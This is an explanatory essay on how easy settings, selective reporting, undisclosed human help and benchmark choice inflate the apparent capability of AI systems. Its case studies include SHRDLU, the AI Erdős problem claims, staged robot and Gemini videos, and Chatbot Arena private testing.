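# Judging AI capability demonstrations staged in easy settings

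## What does a capability demonstration claim, and what makes its setting easy?

In a capability demonstration, the developer or someone else publicly shows that an artificial intelligence (AI) system did something, as evidence of what the system can do. Examples include a film of a robot folding laundry, a live conversation with a chatbot, and a table of test scores at a product launch. Observers cannot directly see a capability, meaning what the system can do under given conditions, so they infer it from performances that the developer has usually arranged.

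Many demonstrations rely on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. MMLU, a popular test of what language models know, has about 16,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 topics (Ananya, *AI's understanding and reasoning skills can't be assessed by current tests*, 2024). A milestone is a named achievement that people use to mark or forecast progress in AI, such as beating a chess champion or passing a bar exam.

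A setting is easy when its task, environment, budget, help or comparison makes success more likely than it would be in the use the claim is about. Whether a setting is easy therefore depends on the claim. A deserted car park is an easy setting for showing that someone can drive in a city, but a fair one for showing that they can drive in a deserted car park. An exam that most people fail can still be an easy setting if the claim is about years of professional work.

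### Existence, reliability and generality

Suppose a learner driver tells her family that she can parallel park. She may mean only that she once got the car between two cones on an empty street. This is an existence claim, a claim that someone or something can do a thing at least once under some conditions, and one honest witness is enough to prove it.

She may mean that she manages it nine times in ten between those cones. This is a reliability claim, a claim about the rate of success under specified conditions. Checking it takes more than one good attempt; it requires a record of every attempt, including failures, as the denominator for any reported success. Or she may mean that her family can lend her the van on a wet evening and expect her to park it on a hill between two strangers' cars. This is a generality claim, a claim that her success extends to tasks or settings she has not shown.

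One of these claims can be true without the others. If she parked successfully between the cones a thousand times, her family would have strong evidence that she can do it reliably there, but almost no evidence that she can park on the hill. Another driver who gets into two spaces out of three, on any street and in any car, has a broader skill but a worse record. People use "she can park" for all of these claims, and they use "the model can write software" in the same way, so a demonstration that supports an existence claim gets cited as evidence for the other two.

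### The choices that make a setting easy

Whoever stages a demonstration makes at least seven choices that bear on the chance of success.

| Choice | How it can make success likelier | Small example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | The developer picks a problem that some cheaper method than the claimed ability can solve. | A multiple-choice question, which a system can answer by ruling out the silly options |
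| Environment | The developer takes away clutter, surprises and other people. | A robot lifts a cup from a bare table instead of a full sink |
| Help | People or software do part of the work. | An engineer splits a long job into ten short instructions |
| Budget | The system gets more time, money or attempts than a user would pay for. | A program spends a day on a question that a user needs answered in a minute |
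| Comparison | The developer sets the system against a weak or ill-prepared rival. | A game program beats people who learned the rules that morning |
| Scoring | The marking rule credits results that a user would reject. | A test counts a right final answer whatever the working |
| Reporting | The developer publishes the successes and leaves out the rest. | One film from twenty attempts |

Real demonstrations often combine several of these. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of visual puzzles by the AI researcher François Chollet. The solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, and applies it to a new grid. Soon after the 2024 ARC contest, a pre-release version of OpenAI's model o3 scored 87.5% on 100 such puzzles. *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, the computer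 scientist Melanie Mitchell's written version of a keynote at the 2025 NeurIPS machine-learning conference, describes the conditions. The computing cost an estimated $5,000 or so per puzzle, and o3 needed more of it than the official contest allowed. The model received each grid as an array of numbers, because models did much worse with the pictures. The score counted only the finished grid.

To test what that scoring rule missed, Mitchell's group gave o3, two other models and a group of people a simpler set of puzzles, and asked for the rule behind each grid as well as the grid itself. When a model's grid was correct, its stated rule was the intended one about 70% of the time, compared with about 90% for people. For the models' other correct grids, the stated rule was wrong or fitted the examples without using the puzzle's concept. The 87.5% therefore measures how many grids were completed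 under those conditions but overstates humanlike abstraction, by an amount that can't be determined from the score alone.

None of the seven choices is improper in itself. For example, a generous budget can be part of elicitation (the effort to get a model's best performance), which some questions call for.

### Why an easy setting weakens the evidence

The size of the discount depends on a quantity from probability theory, the likelihood ratio. It is the probability of the success if the system has the capability, divided by the probability of the same success if it does not:

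likelihood ratio = P(success | capable) ÷ P(success | not capable)

The odds after the demonstration equal the odds before it multiplied by this ratio. This is Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a belief in light of evidence.

An observer who is 30% confident that a system has some capability starts with odds of 0.30 to 0.70, or about 0.43. Suppose a capable system would pass the test 90% of the time. If the test is hard to pass by other means, so that an incapable system passes only 5% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.90 ÷ 0.05 = 18. That raises them to about 7.7, a probability of about 89%. If the test is easy, so that an incapable system passes 60% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by only 0.90 ÷ 0.60 = 1.5. That raises them to about 0.64, a probability of about 39%.

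If 300 out of 1,000 systems have the capability, the hard test passes 270 of them and 35 of the 700 that lack it, so 270 of the 305 systems that pass have the capability. The easy test passes the same 270, but also 420 systems that lack the capability, so only 270 of the 690 that pass have it.

The capable systems performed identically in both cases. The cases differed in how many ways there were to pass without the capability, and a viewer cannot see that by watching the performance more closely, however striking it is.

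By the same arithmetic, failing an easy test is informative. In the example, a failure lowers the observer's estimate from 30% to about 10%, or to about 1% if a capable system would pass 99% of the time. Repetition can in principle make up for easiness, since seven independent passes with a ratio of 1.5 each give a combined ratio of about 17. But passes on the same test are rarely independent, because a shortcut that works once tends to work again. Selective reporting can also turn a hard test into an easy one. An incapable system that passes 5% of the time has a 64% chance of passing at least once in twenty tries. (Researchers call the chance of at least one success in k attempts pass@k.) A video of the one successful run is therefore only slightly stronger evidence than a pass on the easy test.

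In practice, observers aren't given figures like the 5% or the 60%, so they have to find out how well a system without the capability would do. The classic example is Clever Hans, a horse in Germany in the early 1900s who tapped out answers to arithmetic problems with his hoof. Observers suspected his trainer of signalling to him, but Hans performed just as well with the trainer away, and an official inquiry in 1904 found his abilities genuine. The psychologist Oscar Pfungst then varied the setting. As Mitchell recounts, Hans failed when the questioner did not know the answer or when he could not see the questioner's face. He had been reading small changes of expression that told him when to stop tapping. A horse that could count and a horse that could read faces would both succeed with an informed questioner in view, so the ratio of their chances of success was close to 1, and repeating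 the show would not have raised it. Pfungst's changes made the task impossible for a horse that relied on reading faces, without making it any harder for one that could count.

Researchers have run the same sort of control on language models. In the Winograd Schema Challenge, designed as a test of common sense, a model must identify what a pronoun refers to. In one pair of sentences, a tree crashes through a roof, and the speaker has to get "it" removed in one version and repaired in the other. A model can often choose correctly because texts mention repairing roofs far more often than repairing trees. Yanai Elazar and colleagues gave the model RoBERTa nonsensical versions of such sentences, where common sense could not help. Ananya reports that it still got at least 60% right, when guessing would give no more than 50%. RoBERTa had scored above 80% on the original test in some cases, so part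 of that score required no common sense.

### Whether the test measures the ability

The Winograd test lacked what psychologists call construct validity, the degree to which a test measures the ability that people say it measures. The "construct" is something like reasoning or common sense, which no instrument can measure directly. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) credits the formal concept to Cronbach and Meehl, who worked on psychological testing, and applies it to AI.

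*Measurement Without Validity* (2026) describes several forms of evidence for construct validity, which the learner driver can illustrate. Content validity is about how much of a skill the test covers. A parking test with cones on a flat street covers only the part of parking that is convenient to test. Criterion validity is about whether results agree with an outside standard, such as whether people who pass go on to park well in town. A tester can also check that scores correlate with scores on related tests and not with scores on unrelated ones. The test would be measuring the wrong thing if its results mostly reflected how well each candidate knew the examiner's car.

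A test with low construct validity often has a poor likelihood ratio, because there is a way to pass it without having the ability. Construct validity can also be low when there is no such shortcut. The cones test may measure parking between cones perfectly, but it is an error to report the score as a measure of parking in general.

AI developers routinely present benchmark scores as evidence of broader abilities. In *How do we know what AI can (and can't) do?*, Reuel gives the example of GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025, it reported a GPQA score of 87% under the heading of graduate-level reasoning, as other developers had done. Reuel points out that people could use this score to claim that the model reasons at graduate level, that it can write someone's research paper, or that it can help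 with high-school homework. She doubts even the claim in the heading, since the questions cover only three fields and a model can pick an option without reasoning. Her doubt seems right for the research paper, since writing one takes skills that multiple-choice questions don't test. The score is better, though still indirect, evidence that the model can help with physics homework.

The problem extends beyond one product launch. *The Benchmark Trap* (2026) reports a review by Bean and colleagues of 445 language model benchmarks. More than half had a contested definition of what they were supposed to measure, or no definition, and slightly under half were released without any argument or data to support their validity. A benchmark with these gaps may still be sound, but readers can't judge how far its scores generalize. This matters most for tests presented as measures of general ability, which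 Raji and colleagues singled out in a critique that *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?* (2025) treats as a central reference point.

### SHRDLU and the world of toy blocks

AI researchers argued about easy settings long before there were language models to test. Between 1968 and 1970 Terry Winograd, then at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), wrote SHRDLU, a program that held typed conversations about a simulated table of coloured blocks and pyramids and moved them with a simulated arm. When told to pick up a big red block, it first found a place for the green block on top of it. The table held three pyramids, so when told to grasp "the pyramid", it answered that it did not know which one was meant. A few exchanges later, just after a particular pyramid had been mentioned, it took "the pyramid" to mean that one. About fifty words were enough to describe everything in this world.

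SHRDLU certainly did these things at least once, but how reliably it did them is less clear. In *SHRDLU resurrection* (2002), a web page that collects memories of the program, one witness reports seeing it crash "a lot", while another, Winograd's first research student, recalls that the original version "ran like a top and never broke". They may both be right, since the student also described how the program deteriorated as the operating system changed. In *Oral history interview with Terry Allen Winograd*, Winograd (1991) said that he had worked through the famous dialogue line by line. A question close to one in the script would probably have got an answer, but nobody had tried to make the program usable by strangers, because the pressure was to produce something to demonstrate.

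In *What Computers Still Can't Do* (1992), the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus challenged the claim of generality made for SHRDLU. He judged it a major achievement compared with earlier language programs, because it was more general than they were, but no progress at all towards the understanding that people use in everyday life. Winograd himself had written of those earlier programs that one "may succeed by carefully choosing the problem it will attack", and Dreyfus in effect applied the remark to SHRDLU.

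Hubert Dreyfus's argument concerned micro-worlds, small domains that a programmer can analyse in isolation. Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert, who ran the MIT laboratory, hoped to build many of these and combine them. One of their examples was the fable in which a fox flatters a crow into singing so that it drops its meat. To follow the story, a program needs some account of flattery, which makes sense only to someone who knows that people say things for purposes other than telling the truth. Understanding those purposes requires knowledge of the rest of human life. Minsky and Papert saw this and still expected a compact theory of flattery, but Dreyfus thought their own example undermined their approach. He and his brother Stuart later put the point more strongly in *Making a Mind Versus Modeling the Brain* (1988), calling micro-worlds "isolated meaningless domains". They argued that the worlds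 of business or the theatre are elaborations of a common-sense world that everyone in them already shares, so nobody can assemble that shared world out of small pieces that lack it.

SHRDLU's methods would have worked on the blocks whether or not they could handle flattery, because the blocks world contained no people. The likelihood ratio is therefore 1, and the success is no evidence about flattery. There was also reason to doubt that the methods would work on larger problems of the same kind. A program that searches through ten options at each step has a thousand sequences to consider for a three-step problem and ten billion for a ten-step one. The mathematician James Lighthill blamed this "combinatorial explosion" for much of the disappointment in the AI of his day. Minsky and Papert had observed in 1969 that perceptrons, the early neural networks built by a rival school, did well on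 very simple problems but deteriorated rapidly on harder ones.

Minsky and Papert (1971) defended the use of simple cases in *Progress Report on Artificial Intelligence*. They admitted that a micro-world is a "fairyland", and that almost every statement about it would be false of the real world. But they compared it to an engineer's first model of a vibrating structure, which is also unrealistic because it assumes perfectly rigid parts and no friction. That model gives infinite resistance at a certain frequency, which is absurd. The result is still useful, because experience with such models has shown that the real structure has a resonance near that frequency. The engineer then makes a second model that includes damping, uses it only in that range, and may go on to make others. Minsky and Papert also held that a young science does best to understand a few particular problems very thoroughly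 before it attempts general theories.

Dreyfus and Dreyfus granted much of this. They wrote that theories of the physical universe often grow from simple, isolated systems, and can do so because the phenomena presumably follow from lawlike relations among basic elements. But they denied that everyday understanding is built that way. The disagreement was therefore about what the simplification had removed. An engineer who leaves out friction knows how to add it back to the equations. If purposes and shared background are what make language intelligible, a programmer who leaves them out has no equation to add them back to. The advice to study a few problems deeply is sound, and it is a reason to work in an easy setting, but it gives no reason to expect that a success there will carry over.

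Later events supported the critics of micro-worlds. Winograd tried to extend SHRDLU beyond the blocks, and in 2004 he told the makers of *SHRDLU resurrection* that the limits he ran into had led towards his later philosophical views. Language models now routinely handle questions about flattery, which no one would have expected from the more pessimistic readings of Dreyfus. But these models come from the neural-network tradition, which Dreyfus and Dreyfus were already describing as a real possibility in 1988, and they owe little to the plan of joining small worlds together.

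## What can one successful run or video show?

SHRDLU really did hold its conversation about blocks, and one genuine success is enough to show that a system can do something. Most audiences also want to know how often the system would succeed again. Estimating that requires knowing how many attempts the developer made, including any that nobody outside the company saw.

### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

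Suppose a system succeeds with probability p each time it tries a task, and the attempts are independent, so that the result of one does not change the chances of the next. It fails a single attempt with probability 1 − p. Independent probabilities multiply, so it fails k attempts in a row with probability (1 − p)^k. In every other case it succeeds at least once, which gives

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

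A system that succeeds 2% of the time fails 100 attempts in a row with probability 0.98^100, or about 13%. Its developer therefore has about an 87% chance of getting at least one success to show from 100 attempts, and a better than even chance from 35.

Repeated attempts are legitimate when it is easy to tell a good answer from a bad one. Mathematicians can write a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step, and a proof that passes is correct however many failures came before it. If one attempt in 100 succeeds, the other 99 only use up time and computing power. But someone who has to rely on the first attempt, such as a passenger in a self-driving car, needs to know how likely a single attempt is to succeed.

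Evaluators have to estimate pass@k from a limited number of runs. They could put the observed success rate into the formula above, but the result would be too low on average. The standard method is to make n runs, with n at least as large as k, count the c successes, and calculate

estimated pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k)

Here C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a, and is zero when b is larger than a. The fraction is the share of possible groups of k runs in which every run failed.

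Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, gave OpenAI's model GPT-6 Astra repeated attempts at open problems in mathematics. It solved one of them in 2 of 4 attempts. There are six ways to pick two attempts out of four, and only one of those pairs consists of two failures, so the estimate of pass@2 is 5/6, or 83%. The estimate of pass@1 is 50%. (The attempts differed in budget and set-up, so these figures illustrate the method and do not measure the model precisely.)

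The number of attempts also matters when people compare benchmark scores. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that GPT-5 Pro solved six of 48 very hard problems in each of two runs, but eight in total because the two sets differed. It therefore scored 13% on each run and 17% on the two combined. Comparing that 17% with another model's score from a single run would give GPT-5 Pro an unfair advantage.

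### What a single run supports

Suppose a developer truthfully reports that its system ran only once and succeeded. The observed success rate is 100%, but a single run leaves most other rates possible too.

The lower limit of an exact 95% confidence interval is the success rate, p, below which a result at least this good would have less than a 2.5% chance of occurring. With one run, the chance of a success is p itself, so the lower limit is 2.5%. The upper limit is 100%. A single disclosed success therefore rules out little except that the system almost always fails.

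More runs narrow the interval, though slowly. If all n runs succeed, the lower limit is the nth root of 0.025, which is 16% for two runs and 69% for ten. GPT-6 Astra disproved another of the problems in all six attempts, which gives a lower limit of 54%. To support a claim of at least 95% reliability this way, a developer would need 72 successes in a row.

Even the weak limit of 2.5% holds only if the developer made a single run. If the developer was prepared to make 100 attempts and show whichever one worked, the chance of having a success to show is 1 − (1 − p)^100, where p is the success rate per attempt. That chance reaches 2.5% when p is only about 0.025%, or one success in 4,000 attempts. If the developer would have continued until an attempt worked, any success rate above zero would eventually have produced a video, so the video shows only that the rate is not zero.

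An evaluator who reports every attempt can have the opposite problem and never see a rare success. After 100 failures in 100 runs, the exact upper limit on the success rate is still 3.6%. One remedy is to measure partial progress. Suppose a task has three stages and the system gets through each of them one time in ten. It completes the whole task once in 1,000 attempts, so 100 full runs will most likely contain no successes. But if the evaluator tests each stage 100 times, starting each test with the earlier stages already complete, the system will succeed about ten times at each stage, and multiplying the three rates gives about one in 1,000.

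Multiplying the success rates of separate stages to estimate overall success works only if every route to the goal passes through the same stages in the same order. A system that can bypass a stage will succeed more often than estimated, which is a problem when the evaluator is trying to put an upper limit on a dangerous capability. The estimate can also be too high if a person prepared the starting point for each stage, since it may be tidier than what the system would have left for itself.

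### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left behind well over a thousand questions, some famous and many almost forgotten. Thomas Bloom of the University of Manchester collects them on a website that marks each one as open or solved. Since 2025, companies and hobbyists have tried AI systems on the open ones, and a few have published their failures along with their successes.

The first claim to attract wide attention overcounted the problems solved. In October 2025 Kevin Weil, a vice president at OpenAI, announced that its GPT-5 model had "found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdős problems". According to Fortune's *Did OpenAI's latest AI model solve famously difficult math problems?* (2025), Bloom replied that this was "a dramatic misrepresentation". GPT-5 had found published papers that already contained the solutions. In an earlier post, the mathematician Mark Sellke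 had more carefully described the problems as "listed as open". Weil later deleted his own post, according to eWeek's *GPT-5's Math 'Breakthrough' Gets F-Minus for Hype*.

Sellke and Mehtaab Sawhney gave the accurate version a month later in a chapter of *Early science acceleration experiments with GPT-5* (2025). GPT-5 had found previously published solutions to ten problems and partial progress on ten more. This was useful, since mathematicians had been wasting effort on questions already answered. But it showed that GPT-5 could search a scattered literature, whereas most readers of Weil's post would have taken it to show that GPT-5 could prove new theorems.

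Google DeepMind then ran a research agent called Aletheia on all 700 problems that the website listed as open in early December 2025 (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026, *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini*). Aletheia included an AI checker that picked out the answers most likely to be right, and mathematicians graded those.

| Stage | Number | Share of the 700 |
|---|---|---|
| Problems given to Aletheia | 700 | 100% |
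| Answers that the AI checker passed as possibly correct | 212 | 30% |
| Answers that the mathematicians could mark definitely right or wrong | 200 | 29% |
| Answers that were technically correct | 63 | 9% |
| Answers that were correct for the problem Erdős meant | 13 | 1.9% |
| Answers that also seemed to be new | 4 | 0.6% |

The AI checker set aside the answers to 488 of the 700 problems. The mathematicians could mark 200 answers and found 137 of them fundamentally flawed. Another 50 correctly answered a reading of the problem that the wording allowed but Erdős can't have intended, and that reading often made the problem trivial. Nine of the remaining 13 answered problems that already had solutions in the literature. The other four were new results, but two of them settled only part of a problem.

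The counts give several success rates. Feng and colleagues report the 13 meaningful answers as 6.5% of those graded, but only answers that passed the AI checker were graded. The 13 are 1.9% of all the problems attempted. That is a minimum for what Aletheia could do, since the team did not have enough experts to grade the answers the checker rejected. The relevant figure for someone who wants new mathematics is 0.6%.

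Working out how many of the solutions were new took longer than checking the proofs. The count fell from nine to four as people found older papers. Feng and colleagues warn that it may fall further, and they judged that none of the four would make a research paper by itself. Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, also missed an older paper. On Christmas morning in 2025, he announced what he believed was the first Erdős problem that a language model had solved entirely on its own. Within hours, another user pointed out that Erdős had answered the question himself in a 1977 paper, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026).

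Feng and colleagues published their failures prominently on the advice of Terence Tao, a mathematician at the University of California, Los Angeles. In a social media post that January, Tao (2026) explained that such figures are scarce because people who try an AI tool on an open problem and get nowhere have little reason to report it, and reports of failure spread less widely than reports of success. He put the true success rate on the Erdős problems at "a percentage point or two", with the successes concentrated among the easier problems. With more than 600 problems open, he noted, even that rate produces an impressive number of results.

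Tao drew on a public database by Paata Ivanisvili and Mehmet Mars Seven, which records both failed attempts and ones that seemed to work. According to its website, *Problem Hunting with LLMs*, "solved" means only that a model claimed a solution. The database is therefore better evidence about how many attempts failed than about how many succeeded. Still, Tao's estimate is close to the 1.9% that DeepMind's mathematicians found by grading.

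In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, an essay based on a lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians, Tao (2026) wrote that announcements also tend to leave out the number of attempts, the computing used, the human help, and how much of the answer was already in print. Adamczewski and Bloom built their benchmark in response. Bloom chose 68 conjectures in advance, all open in August 2026 and all difficult and interesting enough that a solution would merit a paper in a leading journal. Each model got one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours of working time, and had to produce a proof that Lean accepted. GPT-6 Astra resolved 2 of the 68, and four other models resolved none.

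Adamczewski and Bloom then made further attempts with GPT-6 Astra, less systematically and often with more money, and the total rose to five. They rightly report the two results separately. The benchmark run cost roughly $20,000, and the full set of attempts cost more than $220,000. Someone told only that the model had resolved five of 68 hard open problems could not tell which amount had been spent to get that result.

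The extra attempts also show that the pass@k formula goes wrong when p is an average over many tasks, because it applies only to repeated attempts at one task with one value of p. GPT-6 Astra resolved one conjecture in all six of its attempts and another in all four, but it resolved none of 56 others in 172 attempts. If every conjecture had the same 3% chance of being resolved on each attempt, six out of six on any one of them would have been practically impossible. A system that averages 3% can therefore be reliable on a few problems and almost never succeed on the rest, in which case retrying will add much less than the formula predicts.

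Selection can still affect results when the list of problems is fixed. In the First Proof project, mathematicians contributed ten research problems whose solutions they had never published, and expert referees judged the answers of four AI systems. Tao reports that for seven of the ten problems, at least one system's answer received at least one passing grade. Because this total combines the successes of all four systems, no single system can have scored above 70%, and each may have scored less.

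The low rates from January are results for particular systems working through a particular list, and none of these percentages marks a limit on what AI can prove. In May 2026 an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a famous question from 1946 about points in the plane. Epoch AI's benchmark page, *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), lists 17 of Bloom's 68 conjectures as solved by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs from OpenAI. That 25% is not the success rate of any system, because it counts solutions by anyone, after an unknown number of attempts.

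Disclosure improved over the same months. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* described its results on ten open problems as "a selection". Noam Brown, a researcher at the company, acknowledged that it had tried other major problems without success, in a remark quoted in thezvi's *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*. Outsiders could only guess how many it had tried. A Mastodon user, theHigherGeometer (2026), passed on a rumour of about 500, which would make the success rate 2%, but a rumour is weak evidence.

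OpenAI's much larger release in October included statistics on the problems attempted. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* says the average result took computing equivalent to about three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's most expensive subscription. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) counts results on 372 of about 4,000 problems, or 9%. It classes 63% of the 372 as full solutions and another 27% as special cases, so the rate for full solutions was about 6%. That is a remarkable rate for open research problems, but it can't be compared directly with the 0.6% from DeepMind's run or the 3% from Bloom's list, because the three sets of problems differ in difficulty.

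### What happens off camera

Unlike a proof, which a reader can check without knowing how anyone found it, a film can't be judged from the footage alone. What it seems to show depends on what its makers did out of sight.

In December 2023 Google launched its Gemini models with a video in which a person drew pictures, moved objects and made gestures while the model seemed to watch and reply aloud. Google disclosed in a note under the video that it had reduced the delays and shortened the replies, but not that the model had worked from still images and typed prompts, which it confirmed when journalists asked. In one scene the person makes three hand shapes and Gemini announces that the game is rock, paper, scissors. According to its developer blog, Google had given the model three photographs of the hand shapes together, asked what the person was doing and hinted that it was a game.

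The model did recognise the game, so the demonstration still shows that it can interpret at least some photographs. The video made it look capable of the considerably harder task of following live events, picking out the moments that matter and commenting on them without a hint. To judge whether it could do that, viewers would have needed to know that a person had chosen the frames, what the typed prompts said, and how long the replies really took.

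Remote operation of robots raises a similar problem. At a Tesla event near Los Angeles in October 2024, the company's humanoid Optimus robots served drinks and chatted with guests. The robots could walk without help, but people were remotely controlling some of their other actions, and Tesla made no general announcement of this. A guest who thought the robots were autonomous would have credited the software with the operators' judgement. If a person is guiding its hands, a robot can serve a drink equally well with good autonomous software or with none, so the likelihood ratio is 1 and the success is no evidence about autonomy. It is still good evidence about the motors, balance and grip.

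A case from October 2025 shows how much disclosure matters. The robotics company 1X had begun taking orders for NEO, a humanoid robot for the home, and let Joanna Stern of The Wall Street Journal try it. NEO slowly fetched water from a refrigerator and put dishes in a dishwasher, while an operator in a virtual-reality headset controlled everything she saw it do. Because Stern reported this, her audience could see that the demonstration tested the robot's body and the remote-control system. It gave them almost no evidence about whether NEO could do the same chores unaided.

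Companies now often caption robot videos to say that the robot is acting autonomously and the video plays at normal speed. If true, such a caption rules out the tricks described above, but it omits the number of takes. A caption like "11 of 40 takes succeeded, with nobody controlling the robot" would be far more useful. From that, a viewer could estimate the success rate in that room at between about 15% and 44% (the exact 95% confidence interval).

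## How much does the choice of benchmark change the result?

A developer who publishes a table of test scores chooses which tests to include, much as someone filming a robot picks the best take. Every score may be accurate, but readers can't see which other tests the developer might have included or how the system did on them.

*The UCR Time Series Archive* (Dau, Bagnall and colleagues, 2018) uses a mock research report to show how much the choice of benchmark can mislead. The archive is a public collection of time series, which are sequences of measurements such as heartbeat traces. Researchers use it to compare programs that sort these sequences into classes. The mock report compared a method called FQT with a standard method. Both give each new series the label of the most similar training example, and they differ only in how they measure similarity. FQT made fewer errors on each of the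 20 datasets in the report, and on one it cut the error rate from 14.8% to 8.0%.

First Quarter Truncation (FQT) discards the first 25% of every series and applies the standard method to the rest. There is no reason to expect this to help in general, and it doesn't. FQT lowered the error rate by at least one percentage point on only 19 of the archive's 85 datasets. Its losses were generally larger than its gains, and on one dataset its accuracy fell by 23 points. A random sample of 20 datasets would have included four or five of the 19 wins on average.

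All the numbers in the mock report came from real, repeatable experiments. Dau and colleagues wrote it because many genuine papers cover only part of the archive without explaining why. One used 22 datasets, for example, and another used 48 of the 85. Dau and colleagues argued that an outsider cannot tell whether an author picked the datasets before or after seeing the results, though they did not accuse anyone of cheating.

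### Thirteen forecasting methods

FQT is a deliberately silly method, but Roque, Soares and colleagues (2024), in *Cherry-Picking in Time Series Forecasting*, studied how much the choice of datasets could improve the apparent performance of methods that people really use. They tested thirteen forecasting methods, from simple statistical formulas to neural networks, on what they describe as thirteen datasets (their list has fourteen entries), covering subjects such as tourism and road traffic. They measured each method's error as a percentage, ranked the methods on subsets of the datasets, and looked for the subsets on which each method ranked highest. An author choosing four datasets out of thirteen has 715 possible subsets.

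By choosing which four datasets to report, an author could have presented 46% of the thirteen methods as the best and 77% as among the top three. With three datasets, the figures were 54% and 92%. On any fixed set of datasets, only one of the thirteen can be the best, barring ties.

Roque and colleagues found that testing on six datasets instead of three reduces the risk of wrongly identifying a method as the best by about 40%. Even with six, an author could place 77% of the methods in the top three by choosing which datasets to report. The papers that introduced the leading neural-network methods typically used between three and six datasets.

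Choosing datasets selectively could help methods with uneven results the most. Informer, a neural network, ranked anywhere from first to last depending on the dataset, and an author could have picked up to five datasets that made it look like the best method. ETS, an older statistical method, shared the best median rank and was much steadier, although it came twelfth on one dataset.

These percentages describe what an author could do after seeing every result, so they are upper limits, not estimates of how many published claims are wrong. An honest author who chooses four datasets in advance will sometimes get a flattering set by luck, but can't pick the best of the 715 possible sets.

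### Private tests on Chatbot Arena

AI developers can also choose which version of a model to report. The clearest evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website launched in 2023 that became the most influential public ranking of chatbots. A visitor types a prompt, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. The Bradley-Terry statistical model converts the votes into a score for each chatbot, adjusted for the strength of its opponents. A 100-point lead means winning about 64% of head-to-head contests.

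*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million of these contests. It found that the Arena had let a few companies test several unreleased versions of a model at once, under disguised names, without having to publish all the scores. It attributed 27 private versions to Meta in the month before the release of its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on a separate leaderboard for models that handle images. It attributed ten to Google between January and March 2025 and found none from academic laboratories.

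Publishing only the top score raises the expected result for two reasons. Some versions are better at pleasing voters, and every score contains chance error because it rests on a limited number of votes. To show the effect of chance alone, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a small model. One scored 1052 and the other 1069, and four other models ranked between them. The margins of error were about 20 points either way, so a gap of this size is unsurprising. But a company that published only the higher score would have moved up four places without improving its model. Singh and colleagues also entered two different versions of a larger model, which scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between.

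Going by those margins of error, if a company entered 27 identical copies, the best score would be very roughly 20 points too high on average. If the versions differed in quality, choosing the best could raise the score further. Singh and colleagues simulated that case too, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten versions in one place and about 50 points from twenty in another.

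Several of the researchers work for Cohere, whose own models compete on the Arena, as they acknowledge. Their experiment with identical copies is still persuasive, because any ranking based on a sample of votes will behave this way.

The Arena's operators replied that their policy was meant to stop companies from reporting their highest test score. "We only publish the score for the model they release publicly," they wrote, in a post quoted by the software developer Simon Willison. This partly answers the criticism, because if a company tests 27 versions and releases the one that voters like best, the public gets that version and any real advantages it has. But the highest score is also more likely than the others to have been inflated by luck. The published score corrects for this only if it comes from votes cast after the company chose which version to release. Willison objected that the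 policy rewards gaming and hides the scores of the rejected versions, which would have shown how well companies were doing at building useful models.

The two sides also disagreed about data. Singh and colleagues estimated that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of all Arena data. LMArena replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that it shows the best models more often, whoever made them, to give visitors a better experience. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a training mixture from zero to 70%, the win rate on ArenaHard, a test that closely tracks the Arena's rankings, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. There was little benefit on other tasks. A company can therefore get much better at this kind of benchmark without making its model much more useful elsewhere.

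### Llama 4

Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that Llama 4's scores were "fudged a little bit", as quoted in Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'*. He said the team had improved the scores by running different models on different tests.

Reporting scores from different versions of a model on different benchmarks is not the same as picking the best of 27 versions on one leaderboard. Suppose one version scores 90 in mathematics and 60 in conversation, and another scores 60 and 90. A table that lists 90 for both shows a result that neither version achieved. Readers of a product announcement expect all the scores to come from the product itself.

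LeCun was well placed to know what had happened, though he was leaving to found his own company. The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that he was also critical of Meta's AI work more broadly. In his quoted remarks, he doesn't say how much higher the scores were as a result. Meta's Ahmad Al-Dahle had earlier attributed others' trouble reproducing the scores to differences between cloud services, according to Particle.news' *Yann LeCun Says Meta "Fudged" Llama 4 Benchmarks*. LeCun's account suggests that those differences were not the whole explanation.

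A developer may also help create the benchmark. *The Benchmark Trap* recounts that OpenAI paid for FrontierMath and then used it to advertise its o3 model in December 2024. OpenAI and Epoch AI, which built the benchmark, had agreed to keep the arrangement private until then, and OpenAI promised only verbally not to train on the problems. Without disclosure, readers had no reason to ask what access OpenAI had. Funding a test does not raise anyone's score, though, and a set of problems written by professional mathematicians needs a sponsor.

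### Whether the label fits the benchmark

A benchmark score usually appears under a label such as "reasoning" or "bias", and the label can mislead even when the score is sound. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, tested whether such labels have consistent meanings. They ran 53 language models on 56 benchmarks, 17 for capability and 39 for safety. They dropped four benchmarks because the models' scores were too close together and four because formatting problems had distorted the results, which left 48.

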